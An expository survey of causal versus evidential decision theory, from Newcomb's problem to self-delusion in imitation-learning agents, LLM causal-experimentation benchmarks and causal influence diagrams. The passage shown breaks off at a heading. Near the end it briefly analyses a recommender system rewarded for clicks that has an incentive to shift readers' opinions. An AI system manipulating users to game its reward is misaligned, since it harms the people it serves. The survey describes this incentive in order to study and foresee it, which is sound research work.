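In a problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose he is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make.

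Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility given that she performs it:

Σ P(y | a) u(a, y),

where y stands for whatever else affects her utility, here the contents of the box. If she cares only about money, the values are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

She should therefore take one box.

Causal decision theory replaces P(y | a) with the probability that y would have if she brought *a* about. She cannot influence the contents of the box, so this probability is the same for both acts. If she thinks the box is full with probability p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she should take both whatever p is.

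Heckerman and Shachter's way of constructing states shows where the two calculations part. Two acts and four possible sums of money give 4² = 16 states, but the rules of the game leave only four:

| State | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Full whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whatever she does | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only if she takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full only if she takes both | $0 | $1,001,000 |

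If only the first two states are possible, taking both boxes earns her $1,000 more in each. But her choice is then strong evidence about which state is true, and Savage's formula leaves this evidence out because it uses the same probabilities for every choice. The contents of the box are unresponsive to her choice but still probabilistically dependent on it, a combination that Heckerman and Shachter's inference rules out.

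Suppose instead that only the last two states are possible, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Her choice now gives no information about the state, because the predictor is equally reliable either way. Savage's formula yields 990,000 and 11,000, which are the evidential values. By Heckerman and Shachter's definition, her choice is then also a cause of what is in the box.

Savage's formula is safe only if the states are independent of the acts. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, requiring probabilistic independence leads to evidential decision theory, while requiring causal independence leads to causal decision theory.

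### The smoking gene

Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Of the people who smoke, 80% have the gene, compared with 20% of those who don't. Cancer strikes 30% of people with the gene and 5% of people without it. The rates of cancer are then

- smokers: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25
- nonsmokers: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

If a person values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100, the evidential formula with these rates gives −24 for smoking and −10 for abstaining. Under the causal formula, smoking scores 1 higher than abstaining, whatever her chance of having the gene, because abstaining would not remove the gene.

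Few people side with the evidential calculation here. But many evidentialists deny that their theory recommends abstaining, because population rates are not the right probabilities for someone who knows her own mind. If the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, she can notice whether she has the craving. Among people who have it, those who abstain may carry the gene just as often as those who smoke, and then her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, argue similarly that people who quit in order to lower their probability of cancer get cancer as often as smokers do, and have less pleasure.

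By the same reasoning, an evidentialist doctor avoids the mistake in the hospital records. She wants the probability of recovery given that she gives the drug for her own reasons, which is 0.70 if those reasons are unrelated to severity.

The defense does not cover every case. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes a predictor who considers both a person's inclination and whether she follows through on it. Her final choice is then still informative even when her inclination is known.

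### Ahmed's bets

On average, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with far more money than people who take both. Evidentialists ask causalists why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Arif Ahmed's 2014 book of the same name, gives the usual reply that the situation rewards irrational people. Causalists concede that someone who foresees the problem may rationally turn herself into a one-boxer before the predictor acts, if she can, but they still hold that taking one box is irrational once the predictor has acted.

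Ahmed supports the evidential side with a case he calls Betting on the Past. Alice is confident that the past determines her choice, though she also regards it as free. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second of two bets:

| | If P is true | If P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

The first bet pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if Alice takes it, P is false and she loses a dollar, whereas if she takes the second, P is true and she wins a dollar. Ahmed thinks the second bet is plainly the rational one. Causalists answer as they do in Newcomb's problem that if Alice takes the first bet and loses a dollar, she would have lost ten dollars with the second.

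That answer is harder to accept here. If P is false and Alice takes the second bet, then either the past did not determine her choice or it determined that she would take the first. The table includes this case only because we can fill in a cell without asking whether the case it describes is possible.

Ahmed concludes that causality is "a pointless superstition", a phrase the philosopher Schwarz quotes from the preface to Ahmed's book. If Ahmed is right, a decision maker needs only the probabilities of outcomes given her acts, and Heckerman and Shachter were wrong to think that she needs causes to predict what her actions will do. His argument does not affect their use of causes to answer counterfactual questions, because those answers need not guide any later choice.

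### The threat of a circle

Causal decision theory holds that an account of rational choice "must use causality", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A decision-based account explains causation in terms of choices, so someone who accepts both seems to have explained each in terms of the other.

Hitchcock (1996), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, noticed that causal decision theory and theories of causation handle misleading correlations in the same way. Both divide the possibilities into carefully chosen groups and compare cases within each group, as one might compare patients who are equally ill. The name "causal decision theory" suggests that the theory of decision is built on causation. Hitchcock asked where theories of causation would then get their mathematical structure, and explored whether a prior theory of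 decision could explain it instead.

If a theory of decision comes before causation, it is difficult to explain how to choose the groups. One should group the hospital's patients by severity before treatment but not by blood pressure a week later, although the numbers are identical in the two cases. The theory would have to explain this difference without relying on the fact that the drug affects blood pressure.

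Price and Liu ask whether a causal connection makes an act rational or whether the rationality of the act makes the connection causal. They prefer the second answer and support it with an example from Michael Dummett. A man discovers that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a cost of two pence each time he says it, which makes the example a version of Newcomb's problem.

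In 1954 Dummett called the connection between saying "Click!" and the absence of a bill in the envelope "quasi-causal", and by 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation. Price and Liu think the choice of label creates a dilemma for causalists. A causalist can say that the word does not cause the absence of a bill because causes never come after their effects, but then she must explain why a rational person should care about that rule when ignoring it saves money. Or she can say that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means, but then she must settle whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can say what it causes.

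Price and Liu compare this with chance. Suppose a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. David Lewis would say that the chance of heads is still one half but that one should not bet by it, while Ned Hall would say that the chance is no longer one half. Both would bet on tails. Similarly, Price and Liu say that one can either deny or assert that taking one box causes the box to be full, and that one should take one box in either case.

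A weakness of the comparison is that anyone who sees in the crystal ball how the coin will land changes her bet, while someone who could see into the opaque box would take both boxes whatever she saw.

Price and Liu avoid the circle because they first judge strategies by how much people who follow them can expect to gain, and only then decide what to call a cause. Heckerman and Shachter avoid it by defining causes in terms of what would happen under each act, without mentioning which act is rational. But they must still say which of the four states in Newcomb's problem are possible. Under their rule, no one can observe a responsive variable before the choice. Someone could look into the box beforehand, so its contents are unresponsive and only the first two states are possible. This puts Heckerman and Shachter on the first side of the dilemma, and their rule about time needs a defense in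 cases like Dummett's.

The representation theorems have a more immediate problem, because they infer causal beliefs from preferences. If a person wants only money and takes one box, any model of Halpern and Piermont's kind that fits her choice must include a context in which the boxes' contents depend on what she takes. She might deny believing this and say she is only following the evidence. The theorems recover causal beliefs only from people who choose as causal decision theory recommends.

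### Whether deciding is an intervention

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that the two camps need not disagree about rationality. Both can maximize expected utility given what the person does. They differ about whether to condition on the event that she takes one box or on an action that brings this event about. If her decision is an intervention, nothing that influenced the predictor also influenced it. Her decision is then independent of the contents of the box, and taking both boxes has the higher expected utility under the evidential formula.

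This turns the free-choice assumption into a causal belief about oneself. Stern points out that a person in Newcomb's problem has little reason to hold this belief, because she knows that the predictor foresees what people like her decide. Even slight doubt changes the result. Suppose she is 99% sure that her decision is an intervention, and the predictor has his usual accuracy if it is not. Taking one box then raises the probability that the box is full by 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098. That is worth $9,800 in expectation, more than the $1,000 she gives up.

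Supporters of the idea can reply that only interventions are genuine choices and that standards of rationality apply only to those, so the agent should ignore the possibility that she is not intervening. This reply keeps the causalist's advice, but it means she must leave out of her calculation something she considers possible, or even likely.

Stern finds two further gaps. One is that an intervention is independent of the things it does not affect only if the person has no evidence about its effects. Suppose an oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. A low birth weight is less dangerous when smoking causes it than when a genetic condition does. Given what the oracle said, taking up smoking is evidence against the genetic condition, which smoking does not affect, even if her decision to smoke is a pure intervention. Heckerman and Shachter would exclude the oracle,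 because no one can observe an effect of a choice before making it.

The second gap is that the principle connecting causal graphs with independence is plausible for objective probabilities, but a person can reasonably have beliefs that link two things she considers causally unrelated. To close this gap, Stern requires every option to have the same objective chance just before a genuine choice. He thinks this rescues the proposal but leaves open whether people should accept such a strict idea of choice.

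### Probabilities for one's own acts

Some philosophers defend the special status of decisions by arguing that a person cannot assign probabilities to her options while choosing among them. Wolfgang Spohn made this claim in 1977, and Isaac Levi later summed it up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why bets cannot measure how likely a person thinks she is to make a choice she is still considering. Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the measurement of beliefs by bets in 1926, treated a person's degree of belief as a readiness to accept certain odds. Suppose someone deciding whether to take one box is offered a free $5 if she does. The offer makes taking one box worth $5 more. Her response may show what she wants, but not how likely she thinks she is to take one box.

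Wlodek Rabinowicz replies that this shows only that bets are a poor measure of some probabilities. Liu and Price regard much of the disagreement as verbal. They imagine a person who carries a digital assistant that forecasts her actions. One can count its forecasts as part of her beliefs or not. They find wider agreement on James Joyce's principle that a person may, while deliberating, ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do.

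Neither claim is enough to support the free-choice assumption. The evidential calculation uses the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box, and Ramsey himself noted that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p without having any degree of belief in p. She can therefore conclude that taking one box is worth $990,000 without assigning a probability to her own choice.

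Ahmed attributes to Ramsey a stronger claim that would suffice, namely that a person who is deliberating must treat her present options as giving no evidence about anything in her past. Ahmed rejects this claim, and he argues in *Causal Decision Theory and the agent's perspective* that separating an agent's view of her acts from an observer's leads to inconsistency over time.

In one of his examples, as Weirich describes it, a person may press a button that costs her $1 if a predictor expected her to press it and pays her $1 if he did not. She may then bet that the predictor was right, winning $0.50 if he was and losing $1.50 if he wasn't. If he is right 80% of the time, the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 1.50 = $0.10, so she will take it whether or not she pressed. If she thinks he probably expected her not to press, then according to causal decision theory she should not press. She ends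 up with $0.50 or −$1.50. If she had pressed and not bet, she would have had $1 or −$1, which is $0.50 better in either case.

In the first stage she does not treat her choice as evidence about the prediction, but in the second, once the choice is in the past, she treats it as good evidence. Weirich replies on behalf of causalists that a person directly controls only her current choice. A sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational, even if another sequence would have paid more.

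### Programs that others can copy, inspect or predict

Anyone who has the code of a deterministic program and knows its input can run it first and see what it will choose, whereas people can doubt that anyone could predict them with 99% accuracy. With these sums of money, the evidential formula favors taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the predictor does not have to be very good.

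Suppose two copies of a deterministic program receive the same input, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because it gains a copy 1 point whatever the other does. But the copies will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 points each or 1 point each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory for two isolated people who are likely to act alike.

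The program's code and input determine its output, so asking what would happen if it chose differently requires supposing that something else was different too. *Decision-making under determinism* makes the general point that if the laws of nature are deterministic, one cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed while varying the choice. For the program, one could suppose that someone overrode this single output, which would leave the copy and the prediction unchanged, or that the program had different code, which would change them as well.

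Heckerman and Shachter's advice to name the decision helps here. If a developer chooses the code before anyone copies or inspects it, the prediction and the behavior of every copy are responsive to her decision. Her choice of code is a cause of what is in the box. If someone can only override one output after the predictor has acted, the contents are unresponsive to that decision. It is less clear which case fits the program's own choice. The problem disappears if the program decides with a random number that neither the copy nor the predictor can see, because its choice is then no evidence about either.

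### Sjölander's comparison of decision rules

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), Sjölander proposed comparing decision theories by supposing that someone could set the rule a whole population follows. He has in mind a predictor that observes people, but his framework also fits a developer who chooses a program's code.

He uses Pearl's structural equations and defines an agent as one complete set of values for the disturbances. Together with an act, these values fix everything that happens to her, so they play the part of Heckerman and Shachter's states. He adds a variable D for the decision theory she follows and a variable M for her own model of the world. Let A be her act, U her utility and U(a) the utility she would have if someone set her act to *a*. The two familiar theories then become

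- evidential: choose the *a* that maximizes E(U | A = a; M)
- causal: choose the *a* that maximizes E(U(a); M).

The "M" marks these quantities as the agent's estimates, which can be wrong. Both are averages over the population, so Sjölander adds personal decision theory, in which each agent maximizes her estimate of her own U(a). The evidential and causal versions of this theory coincide, because a given act leads to the same result for her whether she chooses it or someone imposes it.

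He ranks the theories by E(U(d)), the average utility if a policy-maker set everyone's decision theory to d. He assumes that people have correct models of the quantity they should maximize under their theory, and that the theory affects utility only through the act. He proves that, under these assumptions, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to the same act, including evidential decision theory, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory.

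The last result depends heavily on the first assumption, because someone with a correct model of their own U(a) knows exactly what would happen to them under each act. For example, followers of causal decision theory would all take the drug that helps 40% of patients and hurts 10%, while followers of personal decision theory would refuse it if it would hurt them. The gain comes entirely from knowing one's type, which would help a follower of causal decision theory just as much.

 

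Sjölander suspects that some earlier writers already understood causal decision theory in this personal way.

In Newcomb's problem the second assumption can fail, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that he expects someone to take both boxes when the policy-maker switches her from evidential to causal decision theory. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box. Causal and personal agents take both. Causal decision theory then has the higher average utility only if

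Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, changing someone's decision theory does not change the prediction, so Δ is zero and causal agents end up $1,000 ahead. If the predictor can also read eye movements or brain activity, Δ may be large. Suppose he expects 1% of evidential agents and 99% of causal agents to take both boxes. Evidential agents then average $990,000 and causal agents $11,000, the same figures as in the evidential calculation. Here, though, the figures are causal effects, because the policy-maker intervenes on the theory before the predictor acts.

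These results assume that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they lead everyone to the same act. Sjölander also considers rules for taking both boxes with some probability p. If the predictor expected two-boxing with probability p², the best value of p would be 0.0005, which would earn an average of 25 cents more than always taking one box.

A causalist can accept all of these figures, since she already concedes that becoming a one-boxer before the prediction may be rational. She can object that E(U(d)) measures how good it is to install a rule, while her theory concerns what to do once the boxes are filled. For a developer choosing a program's code, the practical question is which rule to install.

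## How a learning agent should treat its own actions

Developers more often train an agent on records of people doing a task than write its decision rule by hand. The trained agent then chooses the action those people would probably have taken. A recorded action reflects what the person knew at the time, but the agent's own action reflects only what the agent knows, which may be much less. If the developers ignore this difference, the agent will treat its own guesses as if an expert had made them.

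### Two doors

Suppose a prize is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. An expert who has some information about the prize picks the correct door 90% of the time. The records include the expert's choices but not that information.

Someone who reads the records should treat the expert's choice as evidence. If the expert picks left, then

P(prize left | expert picks left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

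The expert picked each door half the time, so the agent's model of the records gives each door probability 0.5 of being chosen, and the agent chooses as if by tossing a coin. Suppose it chooses the left door. If it conditions on this choice as if the expert had made it, it assigns probability 0.9 to the prize being there. If it had chosen the right door, it would have assigned 0.9 to that one. Either way, it expects to win 90% of the time but will win only about 50%.

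The agent avoids the error by treating its choice as an intervention. The coin toss does not depend on where the prize is, so the probability that the prize is on the left stays at 0.5. In Dawid's terms, the records come from the idle regime, in which nobody intervenes, but the agent needs a forecast for a regime in which the action is imposed.

This answer depends on the causal structure of the game. Suppose instead that a host waits until someone picks a door and then puts the prize behind it with probability 0.9. The records would look the same, as they did in the two hospital stories, but an agent that picked left would have a 0.9 chance of winning.

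As with the hospital records, an evidentialist would also avoid the error, because her own coin toss is no evidence about the prize. The agent goes wrong by using the expert's conditional probabilities without having the expert's information.

### How the error persists

If the agent opens the door, it finds out at once whether it was right. With noisier feedback, the error can last. Suppose there is a slot machine behind each door instead of the prize. The better machine pays out in 75% of rounds and the other in 25%, and the machines never switch places. The expert picks the better one in 90% of rounds.

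Suppose the agent picks left and wins nothing. Losing is three times as likely with the worse machine, so the odds that the left machine is the better one should fall from 1:1 to 1:3. But if the agent also counts its own pick as evidence, it multiplies the odds by nine and ends up at 3:1 in favor of the left machine. The loss has left it more confident in the machine that failed to pay. If the same thing keeps happening, its probability that the left machine is better develops as follows:

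| Times it picked left and lost | Own picks treated as interventions | Own picks treated as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

These beliefs also determine what the agent does next. After one loss, an agent that imitates the expert picks left again with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 if it treats its first pick as an intervention, and 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it treats that pick as evidence. In the second case, each repetition adds more false evidence. Once the agent is nearly certain of the wrong machine, it picks that machine in about nine rounds out of ten, and its confidence tends to rise the longer it plays.

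This analysis comes from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which calls such errors self-delusions and traces the idea to 2010 work by Ortega and Braun. In its first example, an expert always knows which of two boxes holds a prize and which holds a frog. An agent that conditions on its own choice therefore becomes certain of the prize whichever box it picks.

They also simulated a game with five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and the payout rates are again 75% and 25%. If the agent counts its own pick as evidence, each losing pick doubles the odds that the chosen machine is the best one, relative to any other machine. They ran each kind of agent three times for 20 rounds. Two of the three agents that conditioned on their own picks settled on a wrong machine, and one of them chose the same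 bad machine 19 times and won five times. All three agents that treated their picks as interventions tried several machines and ended up mostly playing the best one. The doubling of the odds explains this pattern, though three runs of each kind only illustrate it.

### Updating on effects but not on actions

Ortega and colleagues' rule is that an agent should learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. Let θ stand for what the expert knew and the agent does not, such as which machine is better. After doing *a* and observing *o*, the agent should update to

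P(θ | set(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

Conditioning on the action would add the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen *a* if θ were true. The nine in the slot machine example came from this factor.

The agent can choose its next action by drawing a value of θ at random from its current beliefs and doing what the expert would do if that value were true. Statisticians call this method Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues note that the agent's behavior converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

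The rule makes no difference if the agent can see everything the expert saw. If a sign above the doors shows where the prize is, the agent's own choice doesn't change its belief about the location. Many tasks are close to this, because the agent's observations soon reveal what the expert knew. The rule matters most when observations are scarce or ambiguous.

Ortega and colleagues imagine a language model that takes food orders but has never seen the menu. It writes, "Cheeseburgers are on the menu." People who write such a sentence have usually read the menu, so if the model treats its own sentence as ordinary text, it will predict further text as if the sentence were true. When the customer says that the menu has tacos, the model agrees, but it returns to cheeseburgers the next time he asks. If developers later add such output to the training data, they reinforce the model's errors.

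A similar problem affects systems that choose actions by conditioning on a goal. Suppose a driving model learns from recorded trips, and a passenger asks for a 20-minute trip. The short trips in the records mostly took place in light traffic. Conditioning on "20 minutes" therefore makes light traffic seem more likely to the model, even though the request is the passenger's choice and not evidence about traffic. The model may then choose a route that is fast only on an empty road.

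In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its own actions. Researchers in the field usually avoid the error because, like Dawid and like Heckerman and Shachter, they assign no probabilities to actions and use each action only to select a distribution over outcomes.

### Training a model to follow the rule

A model that only predicts the next entry in a sequence does not distinguish actions from observations. Ortega and colleagues propose two kinds of training signal that teach a model the distinction.

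For observations they use "factual teaching", in which the model predicts what will happen and the training penalizes it according to what did happen. For actions they use "counterfactual teaching", which requires an expert who knows θ:

1. The model assigns probabilities to the expert's next action.
2. It draws an action of its own from those probabilities, and the game continues with that action.
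3. The expert reveals what she would have done at that point.
4. The training penalizes the model for giving her action a low probability, whatever action it took itself.

This works because the model makes its own choices without knowing θ. Suppose it picks left in the first round of many training games. The left machine is the better one in half of them, so the model can't learn which machine is better from the pick itself. Among the games where it picked left and lost, the expert's next choice is left 30% of the time. In records of the expert playing alone, she picks left again after a loss on the left 70% of the time. The model therefore learns a different response from each training method, and these are the two responses calculated above.

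An older method called Dagger also asks an expert what she would do in situations the learner has reached. It is meant to prepare the learner for situations that never occur in the expert's own games, so a perfect imitator would hardly need it. But the bias from hidden information remains no matter how accurate the imitation is or how many records there are.

Often no expert is available and developers have only recordings. If the model picks right where the recorded expert picked left, the recording doesn't contain how the game would have continued. Switching to another recording that begins with "right" doesn't help, because a different machine may have been the better one in that game. Ortega and colleagues left this case open, but thought a solution would need assumptions about what the expert might have known.

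### Decision theories for a sequence of choices

An agent should ignore its own actions as evidence only if nothing hidden influenced both the actions and the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents for which this condition fails. These agents are part of their environment, and a hidden state *s* can affect both what they do and what they observe. In one example, adapted from the smoking gene problem, the hidden factor is a parasite that makes people fond of cats, and the action is petting a kitten.

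They extend causal and evidential decision theory to agents that alternate between acting and observing. In each theory, the agent predicts its next observation by averaging over the hidden states, and the theories differ in how they weight those states:

| Theory | Weight given to hidden state *s* |
|---|---|
| Causal | P(s given the history so far) |
| Action-evidential | P(s given the history and the next action) |
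| Policy-evidential | P(s given the history and the whole policy from now on) |

Causal decision theory has only one version here. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy leads to the same prediction as intervening on the next action, because interventions give no evidence about *s*.

The two evidential theories can disagree. Suppose the agent may meet a kitten later and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of good health and doesn't pay the doctor. An action-evidential agent has no such sign until it meets a kitten, so it goes to the doctor, and then declines to pet the kitten. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

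Everitt and colleagues also add earlier steps to Newcomb's problem. In one version, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, since the predictor will then expect it to take one box. An evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it doesn't need the contract. In another version, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent prefers not to look, because it would take both boxes once it saw what was inside. A causal agent takes both in any case and does not care whether it looks.

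Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get, a standard that causalists reject in Newcomb's problem. They therefore conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer, since causal agents lose money to the predictor and evidential agents miss the pleasure of the kitten.

All three theories count past actions as evidence, because those actions are part of the history. This conflicts with Ortega and colleagues' rule. If a causal agent used the model of the expert as a model of itself in the two-door game, it would assign probability 0.5 to the left door while choosing it and 0.9 immediately after. Ahmed's example of the button and the bet involves the same kind of shift.

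The two accounts conflict because they make different assumptions about the agent. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's model accurately describes its own behavior, so an agent that has just petted a kitten has learned something about its health. In Ortega and colleagues' account, the agent's model of behavior comes from someone better informed. Whether a past action is evidence about θ therefore depends on whether θ influenced the agent when it acted.

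An agent must represent the hidden variable to apply the causal rule. Everitt and colleagues show that any model can be rewritten to have a single hidden state, with all remaining uncertainty treated as randomness in the environment. This doesn't change the probabilities of actions and observations or the choices made under the evidential theories, but it makes the causal theory agree with the action-evidential one. A model that only predicts sequences of picks and payouts is of this kind. It has no variable for the better machine, so intervening on a pick gives the same wrong forecast as conditioning on it. To correct the forecast, the agent needs a model of why the expert acted as she did.

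### What records of experiments can teach

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent could learn from records how to experiment, and then carry out its own experiments when it had to act. This would be a way around the limit that the two-door game might suggest, that an agent can never learn to find causes from records alone. Pearl has similarly argued that systems trained only on observed data remain limited to association.

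In the simplest test by Lampinen and colleagues, five variables, A to E, influence one another according to a causal graph that changes in every episode. The agent has five steps to set variables and see what happens. It then receives an instruction to make a particular variable as large as possible. The researchers trained the agent only to imitate an expert who set each variable in turn, worked out the graph and chose the best intervention.

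The training records included no graph in which D affected E, even indirectly. In the test, D was either the main influence on E or lay on the path from the main influence to E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than simple rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or following correlations. A second test had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. The agent learned to experiment on just the five that a cue marked as relevant, including in combinations that never occurred in training.

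These results are compatible with Ortega and colleagues' analysis. The expert in these records started without private knowledge of the graph and discovered it through experiments that the learner could see, so her actions carried no hidden information and conditioning on them did no harm. The records also contained the results of interventions, so they were not purely observational. Lampinen and colleagues point out that an experiment reported in a scientific paper is still an experiment when someone reads about it instead of performing it.

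Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. In each game, one of three features of an object (color, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model could change objects to find out which. It saw four worked examples involving two of the features, then played a game in which the third one mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The test was small, with three prompts per condition, and the researchers had selected examples that worked well for the two familiar features. They expected models with further training on their own actions to do better.

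### Tests of current systems

Whether language models gain anything from intervening is the subject of a direct comparison by Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*. A model receives data on four to seven unnamed variables and must draw the causal graph. In one condition it only observes. In the other it can also set single variables a limited number of times. The score combines the share of its arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds:

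| Method | Observation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm (PC) | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 23.6% | |

The PC algorithm tests for conditional independence and leaves a link without a direction if the data do not determine one. Its score tripled when a simple rule chose interventions to determine the remaining directions. The language models scored no better with interventions than without them. Statistical tools did not help them either. Models with these tools ran more tests, intervened less and drew fewer arrows.

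Deb and colleagues present these figures as a check on the benchmark rather than an evaluation of language models. The figures come from only 48 graphs, some with as few as 15 rows of data, and the graphs had so many arrows that random guessing did fairly well. Newer models than the two tested were available by the time the results appeared.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a task closer to practical work. The output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data center, has fallen. An agent has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a fix. The controls have realistic names but randomly assigned effects, so the agent cannot rely on general knowledge. The observational data may also be misleading because of confounding or selective recording. To pass, the agent must recommend a fix that achieves at least 90%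 of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes.

On 54 such systems, GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, stayed below 4%. Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. In the first run, the percentages that reached each stage were:

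| | Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | Also moved it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 11 |

The second column is the most relevant to the difference between observing and intervening, because in some systems the correlation points the wrong way. The GPT-6 models usually found the right direction anyway, and more often failed because they missed the right dose or a second control. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or of those where a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

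A separate set of questions specified which causal effect or decision the agents should investigate. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the simplest questions correctly in their best setup. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the strongest models on the harder questions, though it almost never repaired a system. Using an intervention is evidently easier for these models than deciding which one to try.

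Agents have had difficulty choosing experiments in other studies too. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in which language-model agents designing genetic and molecular experiments behaved much the same when the feedback was scrambled. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller asked ten agents to identify the mechanism of a chemical reaction. The stronger agents did better than Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment from earlier results. Weaker agents often revised their hypotheses correctly but were less reliable at turning them into useful experiments.

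Training can improve an agent's choice of interventions. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to propose interventions on a system whose causal graph it already knew. At each step the model proposed four interventions, and it learned to prefer the most informative to the least informative. On a system of five variables, the median error in the estimated equations was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian method of experimental design. The model learned to concentrate its interventions on the causes of variables that have several causes, a strategy that also has theoretical support. However, the method ranks the four proposals by generating data from the real system for each, which in a laboratory would mean running all four experiments.

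Success at such tasks is limited evidence that an agent represents causes. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a short program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working fix for 51% of the systems. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, found one for 53%. The program has no causal model of the system and works by trying things and keeping what helps. It also keeps all its data in memory, whereas the agents had to rely on their notes and on code they ran on the stored data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%, so some of its failures came from losing track of evidence. Across all the models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account of the causes.

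## What an agent's behavior reveals about its decisions and causal knowledge

A few successful decisions reveal little about what an agent knows, as Chen and colleagues' short program illustrates. An observer can learn more by watching how an agent's decisions change when its environment does. Researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators have used such changes to determine which parts of a system make decisions and what causal information an agent needs to succeed.

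### Diagrams that take causes as given

Much of this work uses causal influence diagrams, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* defines as influence diagrams whose arrows all represent causal relationships. Heckerman and Shachter derived causal arrows from a decision maker's beliefs about what her choices could change, whereas someone who draws a causal influence diagram starts with the arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives* acknowledges that this requires already knowing the causal relationships, but points out that they often follow from how developers designed the agent and its objective.

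Developers can use influence diagrams to predict what an AI system will try to influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) combines these diagrams with Pearl's structural equations to define which variables an agent has an incentive to control and which it has an incentive to respond to. In a diagram with one decision, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. For example, a system that recommends articles may change readers' opinions, which may affect how many articles they click on. If the developers reward the system for clicks, it can have an incentive to influence opinions.

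This analysis can go wrong if someone labels the wrong variables as decisions or utilities. Heckerman and Shachter's decision maker knows which decisions are hers, but an engineer examining a complex AI system may not know which of its parts make decisions.

### A test for decisions

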